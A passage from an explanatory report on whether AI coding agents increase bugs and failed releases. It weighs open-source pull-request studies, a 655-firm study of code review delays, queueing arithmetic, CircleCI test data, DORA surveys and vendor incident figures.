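Another approach is to work backwards from bug fixes to find the changes that introduced the bugs. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same Python repositories. They identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug" or "fix". They then used an algorithm called SZZ to find the commit that had last changed the lines each fix altered, and treated that commit as the source of the bug.

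The researchers divided each project's use of agents into four stages. In every stage, agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and even there it was negligible.

But SZZ makes many mistakes. In an earlier test of the version that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used, 61% of the commits it flagged had not caused the bug, and it missed a third of those that had. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 agent pull requests introduce a bug, compared with 62 of every 1,000 by people, which is about the gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. If false alarms were equally common in both groups, SZZ would flag about 172 agent pull requests and 151 human ones, so a 60% difference would shrink to 14%. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had only about 570 pull requests per group in each stage, so chance could easily hide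 or reverse a difference that small. Their study is good evidence against a very large increase in bugs, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

### Easier tasks and rejected code

Developers choose which jobs to give to AI, which complicates the comparison, as it does for security. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks. In the Kiln project, for example, developers merged a small Codex change to the test configuration within about a day. A later pull request from Codex was still incomplete after five weeks, and a developer who had already fixed much of it closed it without merging.

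A study of merged code leaves out pull requests that were never merged, which include more than half of Copilot's in Kraishan's data. Copilot's pull requests also received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. If its merged code holds up well, those reviews may be part of the reason, and a team that reviewed less carefully could not expect the same result. However, a rejected pull request is not necessarily defective. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a manual study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests had clearly failed at the task.

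Xia and Miller found some direct evidence that review matters when they compared projects by the share of changes merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the rate at which developers changed agents' code, relative to the rate for people's code, was about 6% higher. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so better reviews would not necessarily remove the difference.

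The labels "agent" and "human" are uncertain. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests and found that people had written all the important code in 6.2% of them and shared the work in another 21.8%. The human group probably includes unlabelled AI code, as GitGuardian's did. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Projects before and after adopting an agent

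Comparing whole projects before and after they adopt an agent avoids having to label every line as AI-written or human-written. It can also reveal indirect effects, such as people writing worse code because the surrounding code has become harder to follow. But it is hard to work out what would have happened without the agent.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a method called difference-in-differences. It treated a project's first agent pull request as the moment of adoption, and matched the project with similar ones that had not adopted an agent. Suppose warnings from a code scanner rise from 100 to 130 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 110 in the others. The method attributes only the extra rise in the adopting projects to the agent, which in this example is about 18% (130 compared with 110).

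The result for warnings was roughly the same. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 39%. Both increases were similar in 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool and in 117 that had already used an AI code editor, although the rise in warnings in the second group could have been chance. The first group also added 77% more lines a month, but complexity rose in the second group without a clear change in output.

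A similar study by He and colleagues covered the adoption of Cursor. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), it found that warnings rose 30% and complexity rose 41%, and that both increases lasted after the initial gain in speed had faded. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but Agarwal and colleagues deliberately followed the methods of He and colleagues, so any flaw in the design could affect both.

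In projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was higher than in the matched projects two months before the first agent pull request. Something else, such as a push to build a large new feature, may have led these teams both to write more complicated code and to try an agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which makes it less certain how much of the increases agents caused. Scanner warnings and complicated functions are also not defects, though they might lead to defects later, and the study did not count failures.

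None of these studies links a pull request to a deployment, or to a failure that a user experienced. There is no record of whether the faulty versions of the 203 agent pull requests with confirmed fixes were ever deployed. Companies can find this out more easily because they run their own software and can trace an incident to the change that caused it. They also have paid reviewers and stricter release procedures than many volunteer projects, so their defect rates could be quite different. Long studies inside companies are still rare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, before and after managers required them to use AI, but it focuses on where the extra work went, especially in code review.

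## Are code review and testing keeping up with AI-written code?

Inside companies, the strain should show first in code review, because it depends more on people's time than any other check. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the figure for the year before. Reviewers' workload has grown less than that, because they approve whole pull requests rather than single commits.

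The best evidence from companies suggests that reviewers have become slower and stricter, and that bug reports have not risen. Automated tests failed unusually often in early 2026, though pass rates have partly recovered since.

### A study of 655 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, measures what happens to software teams after their employer adopts AI coding tools. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Jellyfish combines personnel records, code changes and reviews from services such as GitHub, calendars, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. It also collects tasks from Jira, where teams list their work. Chen and Stratton could therefore follow work from the first lines of code to the finished task, which the open-source studies could not do.

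The paper has gone through several revisions. The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to a newsletter article summarising it, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The November figures below come from that article.

Chen and Stratton used a staggered version of the difference-in-differences method that Agarwal and colleagues applied to open-source projects. Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use those that had not yet adopted them, or never did, to estimate how the earlier adopters would have fared without agents.

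The comparison works only if early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by noting that a firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial before it buys. How long this takes varies a lot, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. Their argument is reasonable but can't be proved, and a large new project could still lead a firm both to buy the tools and to write more code, as in the open-source study. As agents spread, there are also fewer firms without them to compare against.

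The date of adoption is also only approximate. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton used the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Some engineers will have used a personal account before then, and others will have ignored the new tool for months. Both make the measured effect smaller than the effect for an engineer who actually switches to an agent.

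### More code and slower reviews

After firms adopted agents, they wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests. They resolved only 13.7% more Jira issues, and that increase was borderline statistically significant. Resolved issues are a good measure of finished work because teams resolve an issue once its code is live.

Much of the extra code was held up in review. The time from opening a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review took 58.5% longer. These three figures must be separate estimates, since the total would otherwise have risen by between 58.5% and 59.9%. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments on each change.

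The estimates changed a good deal between versions:

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events, such as commits and meetings | about 300 million | 445 million |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change, +12% at most | +13.7%, borderline |

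The new estimate for finished work is above the range that Chen and Stratton considered compatible with their data in August. The five extra months probably account for some of the change, since firms had newer agents by then and more time to get used to them. But the sample also shrank by 63 firms. Woodruff doesn't explain why, and a different set of firms could shift the results even if the effect of agents stayed the same. Code grew much faster than finished work in both versions, and that pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

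Bigger tasks could have produced the same pattern, since a team that takes on larger jobs finishes fewer of them. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average predicted time.

Older coding assistants had much weaker effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. This may explain why Jellyfish wrote that its own data showed pull requests moving through faster when it introduced a preliminary version covering 500 companies.

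*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used different data, from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it. Developers who used every kind of AI tool made 180% more commits, but the gain fell to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. The gap is less clear because the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the later stages, including review, testing and release.

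### Why review queues grow suddenly

In theory, a third more pull requests can increase review times by far more than half when reviewers are already near capacity.

Suppose one senior engineer at the online shop can review 10 pull requests a day, and 8 arrive on an average day. Some still have to wait, because arrivals are uneven. If 13 arrive on Monday, a few are left over for Tuesday. If only 5 arrive on Wednesday, the reviewer runs out of work and can't save the idle hours for the next busy day. When arrivals and review lengths both vary at random (in the standard model, with Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times), the average time a pull request spends waiting and under review is:

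**average time in days = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day)**

For the shop this is 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. The review takes a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. Multiplying the average time by the daily arrivals gives the average number of pull requests waiting or under review, a rule called Little's Law. The table shows what happens as arrivals increase:

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity used | Average wait plus review | Pull requests waiting or under review |
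|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.84 | 98.4% | 6.25 days | about 62 |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The August version of the Harvard study reported a 23% rise in pull requests, which would increase the number arriving each day from 8 to 9.84. That would use up nearly all the reviewer's spare capacity, so the average time to get through review would grow more than twelvefold. With the November figure of 35.7%, almost 10.9 would arrive each day. The reviewer could never catch up, and the backlog would grow by about 56 pull requests in a quarter of 65 working days.

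Small reductions have a similarly large effect. If developers at the shop held back a tenth of those 9.84 pull requests, the average time would fall from 6.25 days to about 0.9. Adding a tenth more reviewing capacity would have about the same effect.

Extra review capacity is hard to find, though, because few people know any given piece of code well enough to review it. Chen and Stratton found that 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the August version, describes one of their interviews. Only one senior engineer could approve changes to a junior engineer's project, and looked at the junior's work about once a week.

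Specialisation like this makes queues longer even when there are enough reviewers overall. If two reviewers have separate queues, and each receives 8 pull requests a day and can handle 10, a pull request takes half a day on average, including waiting and review. If either reviewer could take any change from a shared queue, the average would fall to a little over a quarter of a day.

### Why the measured delays are smaller

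The 56% increase that Chen and Stratton measured is far less than twelvefold, mainly because firms increased their review capacity. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

In the shop, 43.4% more review labour would raise capacity from 10 pull requests a day to 14.3 if each review took as much work as before. With 10.9 pull requests arriving a day, the average time would then fall below a third of a day, shorter than before the agents came. If each review took 18% more work, perhaps because more changes needed a second round, capacity would be only 12.1 and the average time would be 0.78 days, 56% longer than the original half day. The 18% is chosen to match the delay that Chen and Stratton found, and real firms did not all start at 80% of capacity. Still, extra reviewers and harder reviews could together produce a delay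 of that size.

The formula also leaves out several things that keep real delays down. It gives a long-run average, which a queue near capacity takes a long time to reach. At 9.84 arrivals a day, the shop's backlog would still be less than half its long-run size after three months. Developers who see a long queue may hold back a change or ask a different colleague. Many teams at the firms in the study also already had plenty of spare capacity.

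Measured delays can also understate the problem. The time from opening to approval can be measured only for approved pull requests, so a change that has waited for months isn't counted until someone approves it.

*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory. It describes an imagined company whose first report after adopting AI looks excellent, but whose second report, six months later, shows longer review queues and more incidents. Chen and Stratton's data support the part about queues but can't test the part about incidents.

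### Are reviewers catching worse code?

Woodruff sees the slower reviews as evidence that code review is working under a heavy load. The number of pull requests rose much more than the amount of finished work, which increased only a little, and Woodruff attributes the difference to reviewers catching problems and sending code back. Two days before that article, Woodruff had argued that most teams were approving AI-written code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim, at least for firms like these, because of the Harvard results.

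The results are evidence against careless approval. Reviewers who approved changes without checking them would finish sooner and comment less, but these reviewers took longer and commented more. Review labour also grew almost as much as lines of code (43.4% and 44%), so reviewers had about as much time available per line as before. Houck's worry that people approve large pull requests without checking them may still be right for some teams, but not for the average firm in this study.

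It is less certain that the code reaching reviewers got worse. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The obvious explanation is that there was more to correct. Chen and Stratton allow for this in their model, where AI can change the quality of a draft as well as the speed of writing it.

Other explanations fit too. Pipeline Mag notes that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages. Stricter rules produce more requests for changes even if the code is just as good. Reviewers may also ask for more because corrections now take less work. A reviewer who once let a clumsy function pass to spare a colleague an afternoon's work may object to it now that an agent can rewrite it in minutes. Jellyfish suggests that firms may be using some of the time they save for more thorough reviews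 and more testing.

The gap between pull requests and finished work also isn't made up entirely of defects that reviewers stopped. Some of the extra pull requests will have been abandoned experiments or small improvements not listed in Jira. Others were still open when the data ended.

### Bug reports are not incidents

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Taken at face value, this means about 12% fewer bug reports per finished task, because finished work rose 13.7% while the number of engineers stayed roughly constant. Under the identity for escaped defects, reviewers would have raised the share of defects they caught by enough to offset the extra changes and any decline in draft quality.

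However, a Jira bug report only records that something is wrong. A tester may file one about a fault that never reaches users, and the count doesn't reflect severity. The count also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed and any outages that on-call engineers record in a separate incident system instead of Jira.

Engineers who spend more of the week reviewing may also have less time to report small faults. Some defects take months to appear, and many of the firms had used agents for only a short time by August 2026.

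Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on incidents. The closest it comes is one of its 21 interviews, in which an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, which seems likely. A company without enough senior engineers to move into review could have a very different experience.

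The study is therefore good evidence that firms can handle a third more pull requests without a visible rise in ordinary bugs if they put far more labour into review. It does not show whether severe failures became more common.

### The pressure to speed up review

Firms now have a strong reason to make review faster. Chen and Stratton simulated software output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to nearly three times the level in the slower case.

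Woodruff expects executives to focus on the larger number. Teams can speed up review without weakening it by making smaller changes, writing better tests and using tools that help people understand a change. They can also speed it up by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for how fast pull requests must merge. Approval times fall either way, so a manager who watches only them can't tell whether anyone still understands the code. The difference may not become clear until something breaks months later.

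The danger is real, but the 341.4% figure deserves caution. It extends a model five years ahead from a short period with agents, and it measures how much software firms could produce, not how much people want. Eastwood reports that Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in new apps since early 2025 but no matching rise in downloads or reviews. Producing features that few people use does not justify weakening a firm's safeguards.

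Code review already appears to be getting lighter in some open-source projects. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories from the AIDev dataset before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way in a comparison group of 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend rather than to the agents. Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide part of the agents' effect. Whatever the cause, if reviewers everywhere look less closely, they will probably catch a smaller share of defects.

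Awan also found that testing improved slightly and pull request descriptions became much longer after agents arrived, so developers had not simply stopped making an effort. The contrast with the Harvard study probably has more to do with who reviews the code. A company can assign paid staff to a growing queue, but a volunteer maintainer has to hurry or leave changes unread.

Surveys confirm that developers feel the load, but they provide little evidence of how well anyone reviews. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.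 Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that managers used to reject many ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. If managers no longer do this, more weak ideas now arrive as finished pull requests, and reviewers have to reject them.

Measurements of review time also differ widely. In 2025, Faros AI, another analytics company, found that review time rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).

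### Automated tests are recovering

A team can run more automated tests by renting more computers. Testing can still become a bottleneck, because somebody has to find out why a test failed and repair the code.

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies, so it can measure how often these runs, called workflows, fail. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and then merge it into the main branch, the shared version the team releases from.

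At the start of 2026, much of the new code was not reaching the main branch. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches than a year earlier, but 7% fewer on the main branch. In February, CircleCI (2026) put the success rate on main branches at 70.8%, the lowest in over five years and below the 90% it recommends. The typical team needed 72 minutes to repair a broken main branch, 13% longer than the year before.

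For a team that merges five changes a day, a 70% success rate means about three failures every two days, compared with one at 90%. While the main branch is broken, other developers can't be sure whether a failed test comes from their own change or somebody else's.

In most teams, a failed workflow stops the release, so any defect it finds is caught before production. CircleCI describes these failures as attempts to merge into production that go wrong, which makes them sound like failed releases. A low success rate can mean worse code, better tests, or unreliable tests that fail for no good reason. It doesn't directly measure the defects that the checks miss.

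The success rate had risen to 76.7% by the second quarter, according to a July post by CircleCI (2026), but was still well below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. The improvement continued over the summer, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), which covers more than 22 million workflows from August 2026. Main-branch success had recovered from its low, workflows finished faster, and developers repaired broken main branches sooner. The newsletter gives no success rate for August, so it is unclear whether teams had returned to their earlier level.

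CircleCI found that teams were running more checks in each workflow, which makes it more likely that a higher success rate reflects a real improvement rather than the deletion of difficult tests. Passing more tests is still weak evidence that the code does what people want, especially when the same agent wrote the code and the tests.

### Unfinished work

Better test results have not helped most teams finish much more work. Between the first quarter and August, the number of workflows active on a typical day rose by 40% on feature branches and 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the second quarter.

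CircleCI suspects that teams are using AI to start more work instead of finishing more. Its newsletter uses Little's Law to show how this delays each change. A team that finishes 10 changes a week and has 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

The gap between 40% and 17% probably overstates the amount of unfinished work. Agents tend to run tests repeatedly as they revise their code, so a change written by an agent can trigger many more runs on a feature branch than one written by a person. Some abandoned branches are also harmless experiments that use almost no resources.

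CircleCI cites its busiest customers as proof that teams can avoid the problem. In August, the top 5% of main-branch workflows ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier. But the comparison may not mean much. *More code, less delivery*, a critical blog post about the annual report, points out that the average workflow in that report's top 5% took six seconds. Hardly any team could build and test a substantial program that quickly, so many of these workflows may be doing something much simpler.

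Code can't harm users while it waits on a branch for review, but colleagues keep changing the main branch in the meantime. A change that worked when its author tested it may no longer work when it merges. A long review queue can therefore create defects even as reviewers catch others.

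## Do more releases fail when teams adopt AI?

DORA's surveys linked heavier AI use with less stable releases in both 2024 and 2025. Faros AI and DX instead count events in their customers' systems. Faros AI found a much larger rise in incidents, and DX found wider swings in failure rates. None of the three has shown how much of the instability was caused by AI.

### How DORA measures instability

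DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA recruited people through blog posts, emails and social media, and used a survey panel to reach groups it might otherwise have missed. People who follow DORA's work probably care more than most about releasing software well.

Two questions cover instability, one on change failure rate and one on rework rate over the past six months. DORA reports the answers in seven bands, most of them twice as wide as the one before:

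| Rate | Respondents reporting this change failure rate | Respondents reporting this rework rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| More than 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

The middle respondent falls in the 8–16% band on both questions. Rework rates run somewhat higher than change failure rates, as Stephens expected.

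These are estimates, often from memory. DORA thinks they are good enough because teams generally know whether their releases are getting better or worse. That is reasonable for a team following its own progress, but the bands are too wide to show small differences, such as a rise in change failure rate from 5% to 6%.

### From answers to an estimate

DORA combines the two answers into one instability score. It assumes that both answers reflect the same underlying condition, how badly releases tend to go, so people who report many failures should also report a lot of rework. DORA checks its scores with confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers are as closely correlated as such an assumption implies.

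The AI adoption score combines three answers about the previous three months: how much people relied on AI at work, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. It therefore measures a person's habits and attitudes, not the share of a team's code that AI wrote. Since 90% of respondents already used AI at work, the survey mostly compares heavy users with light ones. The survey also provides little evidence about coding agents, because 61% of respondents had never let AI work in the background without direct oversight.

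Heavy and light users differ in other ways too. DORA draws a diagram of what it believes affects what, including a person's role, the size of the company and the age of the software, and uses it to decide which differences to adjust for. It then fits a regression, which for instability amounts to:

**instability = a + b × AI adoption + adjustments for other differences + error**

The important number is b, the expected difference in instability between two otherwise similar people whose AI adoption differs by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). DORA also reports the difference in instability in standard deviations.

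DORA uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior assumption, here that b is probably close to zero, and revises it using the data. This assumption makes false alarms less likely, which is useful because DORA tests AI adoption against many outcomes. The method produces an 89% credible interval, a range that contains b with 89% probability if the model is correct.

The model could easily be wrong about cause and effect, because the survey questions each person only once. A team with unstable software may turn to AI to clear its backlog of repairs, which would also make b positive. DORA acknowledges the problem, and in 2025 it said it would refer to comparisons instead of effects.

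Enthusiasm for AI is a less likely explanation for the link between AI use and instability. People who trust AI might rate everything more favorably, and heavier users did rate their code, products and teams more highly. But they also reported more instability, when enthusiasm should have led them to report less.

### The 2024 and 2025 results

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, it found that heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

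DORA suggests that throughput recovered because people had learned where AI was useful, companies had adjusted, and the tools had improved. It admits that it can't tell from its survey why throughput recovered but stability didn't. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput recovered first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

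DORA showed the 2025 link between AI and instability only as a point and an interval on a chart, without printing a figure. The chart's scale runs from −0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. The methodology chapter's estimate of 0.20, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.26, comes from invented data in a worked example about individual effectiveness. DORA's guide to return on investment, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), reports that instability had the second-largest link with AI among the ten outcomes in the 2025 chart, behind individual effectiveness.

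The survey answers can be used to convert these differences roughly into failure rates. If the bands are numbered from one to seven, the change failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 bands, and moving up one band roughly doubles the rate. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would therefore raise the rate by about 12%, for example from 8% to 9%. A difference of 0.20, the top of the chart's scale, would raise it by about 25%, from 8% to 10%. These estimates are only rough because they assume that the instability score depends on the change failure rate alone. An increase of this size would be hard to notice in one team but could add up to many failures across the industry.

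The 2025 result can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2024, because DORA reported the 2024 figures as percentages and the 2025 figures in standard deviations. It also designed a new measure of AI adoption between the two reports.

DORA also tested the argument that teams can tolerate more failures if AI helps them repair faults quickly, since users may hardly notice the extra instability. If so, heavy AI users should suffer less burnout and less harm to product performance from instability than light users do. DORA found no evidence of this, but its model starts with an even stronger assumption of no effect when it tests such combinations, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

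DORA does not appear to have published a newer annual survey. Its list of publications in June 2026 included the investment guide but no annual report for that year. Harvey (2026) still relied on the 2025 research in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at the QCon London software conference. DORA's evidence therefore mostly describes people using chatbots and coding assistants, before agents became common.

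### Better practices have not removed the link

DORA tested 15 working practices and conditions to see whether they changed what AI adoption went with. Seven of them strengthened its benefits:

- a clear company position on AI
- well-organised internal data
- AI tools that can use that data
- strong version control, which records changes and lets teams undo them
- small batches of work
- a focus on users
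- a good internal platform, meaning shared tools for building and running software

In DORA's published results, none of the seven weakened the link between AI and instability. Among AI users, small batches were associated with better product performance and less friction at work. Frequent use of rollbacks was associated with better team performance, but DORA says that relying on rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. Good platforms were associated with slightly more instability, whether or not a team used AI. DORA suspects that teams take more risks when failures are easy to undo, and considers this an acceptable trade-off.

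The 2026 guide nevertheless recommends better platforms, strong version control and small batches to manage the instability that comes with AI. The advice is sensible, but the survey has not shown that it works for this purpose.

DORA attributes the instability partly to large batches of code being harder to review. Large batches also raise the change failure rate because a deployment with more changes is more likely to include one that breaks something. If the online shop makes 100 changes, each with a 4% chance of breaking something, and deploys them one at a time, it can expect four failed deployments, a rate of 4%.

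Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with an independent 4% chance of being bad. If it deploys them one at a time, about 4% of its deployments fail. If it deploys them in groups of five, it makes only 20 deployments. The chance that a group contains at least one bad change is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, so between three and four deployments fail on average. The change failure rate more than quadruples, although the code is the same. AI could therefore increase measured instability simply by encouraging teams to release more code at once.

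Returning to small batches would lower the release failure rate again without removing any defects. It would still help, because a team can find the cause of a failure much faster in 50 new lines than in 500.

Some teams deliver software quickly and keep it stable. DORA sorted its respondents' teams into seven types, and about 40% of respondents were in the two types that combined high throughput with low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth, but a team with poor tests and a fragile system may still have to slow down until it has fixed them.

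### Two figures that people misquote

DORA's 2026 guide contains a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, which is sometimes quoted as a finding about AI. It is an assumption in a sample calculation. DORA imagines a company that increases its deployments from 50 to 56 a year, takes four hours to recover from each failure, and loses $100,000 for every hour of downtime:

- **Before AI:** 50 × 5% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,000,000 a year
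- **With AI:** 56 × 6% × 4 hours × $100,000 = $1,344,000 a year

The extra downtime costs $344,000. If the failure rate had stayed at 5%, the six additional deployments would have added $120,000, so most of the extra cost comes from the assumed rise of one percentage point in that rate. DORA invites companies to replace all these numbers with their own.

The instability has not been shown to be temporary. The guide describes it as a temporary part of adopting AI, like the dip in productivity that often follows a big change at work, and its sample calculation assumes that dip lasts three months. But the link between AI adoption and instability appeared in two consecutive annual surveys, and the typical AI user in the second had already been using AI for 16 months. Teams keep adopting new kinds of AI tools, though, so some may go through several dips in a row.

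The finding that developers who use AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests comes from records that Faros's software collects from customers' development tools. People also often credit this finding to DORA by mistake. DORA asked respondents to estimate how their releases went and did not count their pull requests.

Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026*, a page from a software company, wrongly attributes a vendor's figures to DORA 2025. It also gives DORA's sample as more than 39,000 people, about eight times the real number, and says that organisational throughput fell, although DORA linked AI adoption to higher throughput. *R0007/2026-03-20/C015*, a fact-checking note (Moore, 2026), rates the same false attribution as "almost certain". The mistake makes two separate bodies of evidence look like one and gives a vendor's figures the authority of a long-running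 research programme.

### Faros finds a steep rise in incidents

Faros's *AI Engineering Report 2026* gives increases of 242.7% in incidents per pull request and 54% in bugs per developer. In Faros's 2025 figures, bugs rose by only 9%, and Dubach, a blogger, reports that teams with high AI adoption had unchanged DORA metrics in a sample of more than 10,000 developers.

Nielsen (2026) reports in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* that Faros blames a flood of AI output into a system designed for the pace and quality of human work. Faros also found that companies were shipping more features and completing more projects than at any earlier point in its data. Nielsen objects that none of this is tied to whether customers are better off.

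A rise of 242.7% means about 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. A company that merges 1,000 pull requests a month and used to have two incidents a month would now have almost seven, and more if the number of pull requests also grew.

The two Faros figures are hard to reconcile. If each developer merges at least as many pull requests as before, incidents per developer have also risen at least 3.4-fold, while bugs per developer have risen only 1.5-fold. The number of incidents per bug would then have more than doubled. That gap is too large to ignore, although the calculation is approximate because averages across different teams can't always be combined exactly.

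AI-written changes may cause more serious failures, perhaps because they are larger or because fewer people understand them. Companies may also have changed how they record incidents. Monitoring tools can open an incident automatically when an alert goes off, and a company that turns on this feature will record many more incidents even if its software hasn't changed. Large companies that adopt AI quickly may well modernise their monitoring at the same time. Until someone separates these explanations, the 242.7% figure is better evidence that something has changed than of how much more often AI-written code fails.

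### DX finds wider swings

In DX's data, change failure rates show wider swings around a benchmark of 4%. An average can hide these swings. If half of all companies cut their rate from 4% to 2% and the other half saw it rise to 6%, the average would still be 4%, even though the second group would have 50% more failures than before for the same number of deployments.

The average failure rate across companies also differs from the rate across all deployments. If the companies with a 6% failure rate began deploying three times as often as those with a 2% rate, the share of all deployments that fail would rise from 4% to 5%, but the average across companies would stay the same.

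Wider swings fit DORA's view that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses a team already has, but they could also come from chance. A company that makes 50 deployments a quarter with a 4% failure rate averages two failures, and one more raises that quarter's rate to 6%.

The 4% benchmark looks very low compared with DORA's survey, in which only about one respondent in six reported a rate of 4% or less. Companies that pay for DX's tools may have better release practices than most. Automatic records also miss failures that nobody logged, while people answering a survey may remember bad releases more vividly than good ones. A team that compares its own survey answers with DX's benchmark could easily blame AI for a difference caused by the method of counting.

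Faros and DX sell measurement tools, which customers have more reason to buy when the effects of AI look large or unpredictable. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI tools, cloud services and consulting. DORA's finding that AI is linked to instability is awkward for a company that sells AI tools, which makes it more credible. DORA's advice to invest in better platforms, however, suits Google's business.

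### Why other data show no rise in bug reports

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. Their result differs from DORA's and Faros's partly because the studies count different things. Bug reports can leave out outages, so they could stay level while the instability DORA measured and the incidents Faros counted both rose.

This can't explain the gap between Chen and Stratton's result and Faros's 54%, because both count bugs per developer. The comparison groups may explain more of it, because Chen and Stratton's difference-in-differences method removes any rise in bug reports that also happened at firms without the tools. A simple before-and-after comparison of the adopters would include that rise.

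In 2025, Faros compared teams that used AI heavily with teams that used it lightly. A difference in bugs between the two groups wouldn't prove that AI causes bugs, because teams that build new products may both have more bugs and use AI more.

But the higher figure may still be right. Chen and Stratton's averages include engineers who hardly used the tools, so they could hide harm among the heaviest users. Firms in their study also put much more labour into review. A company that lets agents write more code without putting more labour into review may see results closer to those Faros describes.

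Chen and Stratton's design is better for isolating the effect of AI, and their results give good reason to doubt that ordinary bugs have risen by half at a typical firm. But they did not measure failed releases, so their study can't rule out a rise in those. DORA and Faros both link AI adoption to more failed releases, though the link is modest in DORA's data and steep in Faros's.

### A steady rate can hide many more failures

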